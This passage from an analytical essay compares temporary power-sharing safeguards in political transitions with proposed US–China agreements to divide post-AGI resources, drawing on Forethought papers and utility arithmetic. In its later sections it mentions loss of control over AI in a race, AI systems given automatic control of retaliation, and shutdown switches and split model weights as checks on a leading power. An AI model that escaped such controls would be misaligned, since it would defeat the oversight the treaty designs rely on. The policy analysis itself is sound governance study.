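| United States: no federal ban on importing enslaved people | Until 1808 | Congress banned the trade from the first permitted day |
| Colombia: two parties share offices | 16 years, from 1958 to 1974 | Both parties kept the main terms, then competed |
| Zimbabwe: reserved white seats | At least 7 years | Parliament abolished them within months of the deadline |
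| Poland: reserved majority in the Sejm | One parliament | The communists' allies changed sides within months |
| South Africa: compulsory coalition | 5 years | The National Party left after two |

The stronger side did not break the agreement before the agreed date in any of these cases. The arrangement ended early in Poland because the old rulers' allies walked away, and in South Africa because the old rulers themselves did. Five well-known cases cannot establish a rule, and they probably leave out temporary deals that collapsed too fast to be widely remembered. Still, the pattern fits the finding by Graham and colleagues that inclusive power-sharing helps after a civil war. In one of their checks, inclusive power-sharing was associated with a higher risk of breakdown in countries neither at war nor recovering from one.

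A protection with an end date works well when the danger is temporary, since officers retire, officials collect their pensions, and investors have time to move their money. It works much less well for a permanent minority, which will be just as outnumbered when the protection expires. South Africa's negotiators addressed this by creating a permanent court alongside the temporary coalition. Colombia's pact had another drawback, because it shut everyone else out of national office for a generation. The guerrilla movement M-19 took its name from the date of the 1970 election, which its founders believed the governing parties had stolen.

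### Comparing the cases

The next table sets out the main protections when a new or stronger majority could have attacked them.

| Protection | Had parties been alternating in government? | Could the majority legally remove or capture it alone? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain's court, from 1982 | Yes, from that election | No | Still works, with long delays in appointments |
| South Africa's court and bill of rights | No, one party dominated until 2024 | Yes, from 2004 to 2009 | Still work |
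| Hungary's court, 2010 | Yes | Yes | Lost its independence by 2013 |
| Poland's tribunal, 2015 | Yes | Only as judges' terms ended | Under the government's control in 14 months |
| Bolivia's limit on re-election | No | Not by amendment, but it could choose the judges' candidates | Set aside in 2017 |
| Chile's appointed senators | No | No | Abolished by agreement in 2005 |
| Zimbabwe's white seats | No | Yes, after seven years | Abolished in 1987 |
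| Myanmar's military quota | Once, in 2016 | No | Never amended, but the army took power in 2021 |
| Fidesz's entrenched rules, 2026 | No | Yes | Mostly removed within months |

Continued alternation in power has the strongest statistical support. Graham and colleagues found that democracies were more likely to survive if they had recently changed leaders by constitutional means, and research on courts found that judicial review becomes more likely as one party's dominance declines. But some countries don't fit this pattern: Hungary and Poland had both changed governments repeatedly before their courts lost their independence, while South Africa's court survived decades of one-party dominance. A party's expectations matter more than past alternation. Fidesz, for example, had just won two thirds of the seats in Hungary and could change the rules to keep winning.

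The case for matching thresholds to the electoral system rests mostly on vote counts. Hungary's two-thirds rule failed when the governing party won enough seats to meet it. Zimbabwe's white members had 20 votes when they needed 31 to block a change, and Bolivia's opposition lacked the votes to stop the governing party from choosing the candidates for the court. Spain's three-fifths rule for choosing judges narrowly held in the Senate in 2026. A well-chosen threshold prevents the lawful removal of a protection, but it did not prevent the capture of Poland's tribunal or the coup in Myanmar.

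Multiple bodies that can block a change help only if different people control them. In 2015 Law and Justice held the government, both chambers and the presidency, so Poland's separate offices acted together. After 2023 a president opposed to the new government protected Law and Justice's judges for years. Graham and colleagues found no effect from the strength of legislative checks on the executive, which gives reason to doubt that adding vetoes generally makes democracy safer. The evidence that independent blockers help therefore comes from a few cases, and Poland provides evidence both for and against.

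Staggered appointments delay a new majority's control of a court. If fifteen judges serve nine-year terms that end at regular intervals, five seats fall vacant every three years, and a new majority needs almost five years to choose eight of the fifteen. With elections every four years, it has to win twice. Poland's vacancies came in clusters, but even a regular schedule would only have delayed Law and Justice, which won twice. No large study covered here isolates the effect of staggering, so the case for it rests on this reasoning and a handful of courts.

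Outside anchors, such as membership in an international organisation, have a mixed record. The European Commission helped to end Spain's deadlock over judges, and the prospect of getting frozen European money released gave Hungary's new government a reason to restore some limits. But European Union membership did not stop the takeover of the Hungarian or Polish court. Britain had brokered Zimbabwe's settlement but had no practical way to enforce it after independence. In Bolivia, judges used an international treaty to remove the president's term limit, and Morales had already run again by the time the Inter-American Court of Human Rights rejected their reading in 2021.

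Moderate evidence suggests that protections last longer when as many parties as possible help draft them. Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions approved by a referendum or an elected convention lasted longer in democracies, though not in dictatorships. However, how a country approved its constitution is only a rough guide to who helped write it. The cases mostly fit the same pattern. Politicians who had been outside Poland's parliament during the drafting later led the attack on the tribunal, and Myanmar's main opposition party never accepted the army's quota. Bolivia is the exception, because the opposition had a real part in the final bargain and still lost the limit it had negotiated.

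## Agreeing to share the future before anyone knows who will lead in advanced AI

Rival states that do not know which of them will lead in artificial intelligence are somewhat like parties before a first free election. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) proposes that they insure each other while the uncertainty lasts. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do. It takes seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up its own improvement. One country might gain a decisive strategic advantage from it, a lead large enough to dominate all others.

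The paper also considers bets between individuals, such as insurance against ending up poor in a very rich future. It describes agreements between great powers as the most promising kind, but also the hardest to bring about. In its main example, the United States and China agree on how to divide future resources before either knows who would win.

### A gamble worth 100 units

Each power controls 10 units of resources today. If they race, the winner ends up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1, and each has an even chance of winning. If they make a deal, each gets 5,000.

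Forethought assumes that each power's utility is logarithmic in its resources, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. With base-10 logarithms, 10,000 units have a utility of 4 and 1 unit has a utility of 0. The race therefore has an average utility of 2, the same as 100 units for certain, while the even split gives each power fifty times as many units.

If *p* is the American chance of winning, the race is worth 4*p* to the United States and 4(1 − *p*) to China. An even split gives each country 5,000 units, worth about 3.7. The United States prefers the split if 4*p* is less than 3.7, or *p* is below about 92 percent. China prefers it if *p* is above about 8 percent. Beyond those limits the favourite wants more than half, though both countries would still prefer some uneven division to the race.

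| American chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

The surplus tends to shrink as the powers learn more. If the odds are even today and next year's news will move them to 90–10 in favour of one power or the other, the surplus will fall from 9,800 to 6,016 in either case. Forethought shows that this tendency holds whatever the starting odds. Two well-informed powers cannot expect the odds to move in a particular direction, and a move towards even odds adds less to the surplus than an equal move away from them removes.

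A power that is already ahead may still want to wait. Suppose the United States has an 80 percent chance of leading, and next year that chance will be either 60 or 100 percent, with equal likelihood. If the two powers always divided the surplus equally, a deal today would give the United States about 5,800 units, while waiting would be worth about 7,100 to it and only about 70 to China. China could instead offer the United States 8,000 units now and keep 2,000, which would leave both better off than waiting. But China's government would have to sign away four fifths of the future to its main rival.

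### How much depends on risk aversion

The gains in this example disappear without risk aversion. A risk-neutral power values an even chance of 10,000 units at almost exactly 5,000, so it has no reason to prefer the split. In Ginsburg's model, a risk-neutral party can still want a court because the court may help a loser more than it hurts a winner, whereas dividing fixed resources takes from one side exactly what it gives the other.

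The 8 and 92 percent limits also depend on how risk-averse the powers are. With square-root utility, which assumes less risk aversion and which Forethought uses in another example, the even split suits both powers only when the odds are between about 30 and 70 percent. Logarithmic utility seems reasonable for a government that mainly wants to survive and keep its people prosperous. It is less reasonable for one that wants to spread its values as widely as possible, since such a government may value the second half of the universe as much as the first.

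Even risk-neutral powers might want a deal if racing is dangerous in itself. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything, could cause a war between great powers or end in loss of control over the AI. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it believes the other will. If the race had a 10 percent chance of ruining both sides, and each side were equally likely to win otherwise, racing would be worth 4,500 units to a risk-neutral power, less than the 5,000 from an even split. But a risk-neutral favourite would refuse the even split if its chance of winning a race that didn't ruin both sides were above about 56 percent.

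### What would hold the agreement together

Forethought accepts that sanctions and a bad reputation would not deter a power that was confident of taking everything. Its example implies how confident that power would need to be. A power with 5,000 units gains only 0.3 in utility by seizing all 10,000, and loses 3.7 if the attempt fails and leaves it with 1. It should therefore break the agreement only if its chance of success is above about 92 percent, the same threshold that applies to signing. An even split could survive a large change in relative power, but not a decisive strategic advantage, which makes success close to certain.

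Forethought's main remedy is balanced growth, in which the two powers expand in proportion and answer small breaches with small retaliation, so that neither gets far enough ahead to win outright. This requires each side to see what the other has, to care enough about future cooperation, and to be safe from any single decisive breach. The nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites and inspections to let each side see what the other had. One of them also limited missile defences so that each country stayed vulnerable to the other. Two AI powers might similarly agree that each will leave its own systems open to attack by the other. Balanced growth could still fail if one country developed the decisive technology in secret.

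Forethought also suggests that governments could use AI systems to bind themselves. A government could give an AI system control of retaliation, so that the system would retaliate even if the government no longer wanted to. This would be a more refined version of Dead Hand, the Soviet mechanism for automatic nuclear retaliation. Or the government could install a system able to damage its own country if the government broke the deal. The rival would have to verify what the system would do, which may be as hard as verifying the original promise.

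The two powers could also jointly build a military run by AI and strong enough to punish either of them. Governments have never dared to create such a force, because whoever captured it could rule everyone. Forethought hopes that the two powers could design AI that nobody can tamper with. They could also merge some functions, as European states did with trade policy and later currency, until neither could easily manage alone. Forethought remains fairly unsure that such a deal is possible, but is more hopeful than not.

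The deal is worth most if the powers sign it early, but the AI systems meant to enforce it would be new and largely untested at that point. South Africa's negotiators also relied on a court that did not yet exist, but they could at least predict how judges usually behave.

### Committing before reflection

People who divide the future early may not understand what they are giving up. Forethought distinguishes this from the ordinary regret of a householder who buys insurance and never has a fire, since buying it may still have been the right decision. The more serious danger is that someone later realises the decision was foolish given what they knew at the time. In the 1990s, Russia gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with high inflation, knew little about shares, and sold their vouchers for trivial sums to buyers who understood them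 better.

Forethought proposes several safeguards, including tests of understanding, limits on how the winners may use their resources, and a cap on how much of their eventual claim anyone can sign away, for example 10 percent. A later AI system could also cancel deals that were plainly misguided when people made them. Most of these safeguards suit individuals better than states, since nobody can require the United States or China to take a test. A cap could work for states, though. States could also agree on who owns which resources and decide later how to use them, which would protect the weaker side while postponing the moral questions.

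Cancellation is riskier between states. A power that had pulled ahead would welcome a lawful way out, as Fidesz did in Hungary, and whoever controlled the later AI system might also control the verdict on cancellation.

In a reply to the paper's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests going further and fixing only general principles, which wiser people in the future would interpret fairly. South Africa's two-stage design was somewhat similar, but it had a court to enforce the principles.

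### Interim terms and fixed votes

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), published two months before the paper on early deals, considers what should happen if the first project to build AGI effectively becomes a world government. Forethought presents it as work in progress that it does not plan to continue.

The note recommends a coalition of democracies working under explicitly interim rules, because people will design a better permanent system once they have had more time and AI to help them. It also recommends that each country's votes roughly match its population at the start and then stay fixed. If votes kept changing with population, a country could seize control by creating digital citizens or using robots to raise children. Giving every country equal votes would leave people in about 100 small countries with at least 100 times the voting power of an American. Forethought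 concedes that fixed votes could become very disproportionate over time.

The model for such an agreement is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the founders signed interim agreements in 1964 that gave the United States 60.1 percent of the votes and guaranteed that its share would not fall below 50.5 percent. Important decisions needed another 12.5 percent, so the Americans had to win over at least some Europeans. Permanent terms took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40 percent.

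The United States could have built the system alone, but it wanted a quick success in its rivalry with the Soviet Union and offered to renegotiate later in exchange for early control. Its allies accepted because everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, which would give them more bargaining power in the next round. Forethought notes that the United States may be less willing to make this trade with AGI if its dominance grows.

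Its allies should also be less willing. If one power has taken everything by the time the interim terms expire, each side is back to the original gamble, which is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units. If one power has only reached a 99 percent chance of winning, and the two divide the remaining surplus equally, the stronger gets about 9,560 units and the weaker about 440. At the start, when each side has even odds of becoming the stronger, that prospect is worth the same as a guaranteed 2,050 units or so, compared with 5,000 under a permanent split. Forethought adds that the powers might race to strengthen their positions before the deadline, which could wreck the interim agreement too.

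The weaker side could therefore lose everything under a sunset clause, unless the danger passes before the agreement expires. Letting the old terms continue until both sides agree on new ones would partly solve this. But that rule also lets either side keep the old terms indefinitely, much as Spain's judicial council stayed in office after its term expired while the parties disagreed.

### A draft treaty and its arithmetic

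Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns these ideas into a rough treaty. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The interim terms would last until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever came first. Five years is a long time if AGI quickly leads to a decisive advantage, as the note on world government assumes.

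The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other founders 15 percent. Countries that followed the project's rules would share 10 percent, and newcomers, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 percent. Ordinary decisions would need a majority of votes, which the United States would have by itself. Major ones, such as releasing a model or changing the treaty, would need two thirds.

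Companies would have no votes. If they bought the entire 23 percent and the count left out their shares, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, just over two thirds. It could then amend the treaty alone, as Fidesz could amend Hungary's constitution. The main proposal prevents this by also requiring the consent of two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, but the draft treaty text omits that condition. Forethought expects many of its details to be wrong, and the omission would be easy to fix.

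### When nobody can lose the next election

A power with a permanent lead would never need the agreement's protection later, unlike the governing party in Stephenson's repeated game. Even a temporary lead might become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) points out that the sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A country that claimed that energy first could outgrow the others without fighting them.

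South Africa is a closer comparison than Spain, because the ANC, like a dominant AI project, did not expect to lose power. But the ANC still needed other people's cooperation during the transition and afterwards. The project that Forethought imagines becoming a world government might not need workers, soldiers or lenders, because it could automate more than 99 percent of the economy and quickly build its own army.

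Rivals inside the winning country may not protect the international agreement either. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give the people controlling it unprecedented power at home, enough to threaten American democracy. A faction that feared losing the next leadership contest might want to preserve the agreement, but only if such contests continued.

Balanced growth is the best available substitute for alternation. It would keep each power constantly exposed to the other, so neither would ever dominate, but if the balance failed once, nothing would restore it.

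### Who could still stop a breach?

Many countries could interfere before a lead became decisive. Katzke and Futerman think a nuclear-armed rival might attack data centres or chip factories in a limited strike, gambling that the war would stay small. Countries that make chips or chipmaking machines, such as Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, could refuse to supply a country that broke the agreement. Refusal would work best while the leading country still needed more chips and could not make them itself.

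The draft treaty is meant to preserve some of this power. It puts half of the project's computing capacity outside the United States and gives the leaders of all the founding countries access to switches that can shut down the data centres. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt each model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and divide them among the founding countries. Using the model would then require the consent of two thirds of the founders.

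These devices resemble a minority veto more than a court, and the other founders would have to use them in time. The switches would be of little use once the United States was running a working copy of the AI in data centres that the project did not control. The other founders may also lack the independence to act, since most are military allies that depend on American protection. To enforce the treaty, they would have to defy the United States just when it was most powerful.

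### Who is absent from the table

The nine founding countries would leave out most of the world's people, which Forethought calls unjust but perhaps unavoidable. China could join only as a non-founding member, because Forethought presumes that the United States would refuse anything more. Taiwan, which makes the most important chips, would not be a founder either, so that China could join more easily. The agreement would be a poor substitute for the American–Chinese deal in the March paper, because China, the rival most likely to need insurance, would have little control over the treaty.

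Non-member countries that stopped training frontier models would get cheap access to AI, a share of the equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Forethought's practical reason for these concessions is that frightened states might otherwise steal models, neglect safety or attack data centres. As in the commitment explanation, protection goes mainly to those who can cause trouble, so a poor country with no data centres or missiles has to rely on the founders' sense of fairness.

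Forethought defends the narrow coalition partly by counting how many people would have a say. Going from one dictator to 100 million represented people multiplies that number by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. But the people added in the second step may have very different interests from the first group, so the count is little guide to how the coalition would treat them. Forethought also points out that even a global democracy would exclude most of the beings who matter morally, since most of them will live in the future or are animals or digital minds. These beings can't sign a pact or punish anyone for breaking it.

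### Competing proposals

Two commenters in the forum discussion want the powers to agree on something different. OscarD worries that two camps could threaten each other or fight as they spread into space, and would prefer them to build one superintelligence together. Each government might accept a joint process of moral reflection because it expects the process to prove it right. A joint superintelligence would avoid the need for a separate enforcer, but the whole arrangement would depend on both sides trusting one AI. Michael Dickens would rather have the powers agree not to build superintelligence until there is a broad consensus that they can do it safely.

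Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement along those lines. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research, with verification because the parties do not trust each other. If it worked, the agreement would delay anyone winning or losing, but the powers would still have to decide eventually who gets what.

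A newer plan, *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues 2026), has the same gap. In it, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. They make all AI research public so that dozens of companies can catch up, and each side remains able to destroy the other's computing capacity. A reply on LessWrong, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan is only half a deal because it lacks procedures for making decisions. Friedman adds in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that letting Chinese firms catch up would attract Beijing but repel Washington. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would have the opposite problem.

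The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes sharing ownership of the company that builds AGI. Foreign governments, including rivals, could buy its shares, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. A country that doubted it would build AGI first could buy a stake in the likely winner. The shares would pay out only as long as the company's home government, which would be the one most able to confiscate them, respected them.

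Official talks are much less ambitious than an agreement to divide the future. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said the new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. A safety channel could help the two governments learn to verify each other's promises.

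### How much carries over

The comparison with political transitions is most convincing when the agreement is signed. Neither power can be sure of winning, defeat could be catastrophic, and each can seriously damage the other in the meantime. The National Party and the ANC reached a settlement under roughly these conditions, despite having far more reason to hate each other. The harm from losing is so large that even a strong favourite may want protection. AI might also allow closer monitoring than any constitution-maker ever had.

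The main difficulty, which a reader of Forethought's newsletter raises, is that powerful parties have often broken their deals. A decisive advantage in AI could remove both the fear and the need for cooperation that have restrained winners in politics. People whose constitution fails can also usually write another, but if a power-sharing deal failed after one side had pulled decisively ahead, nobody would be able to demand a new one.

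Forethought's case for a deal is strongest if the winner takes everything, but that is also when a deal is hardest to enforce. But the winner might not take everything. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, since a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power. If the loser kept 1,000 of the 10,000 units, the race at even odds would be worth 3,000 units to each side instead of 100. An even split would still be better, though by much less, and the loser could use what it had left to punish a breach. The lessons of negotiated transitions apply much better to a world where the loser keeps something than to one in which a single country can disarm all the others.
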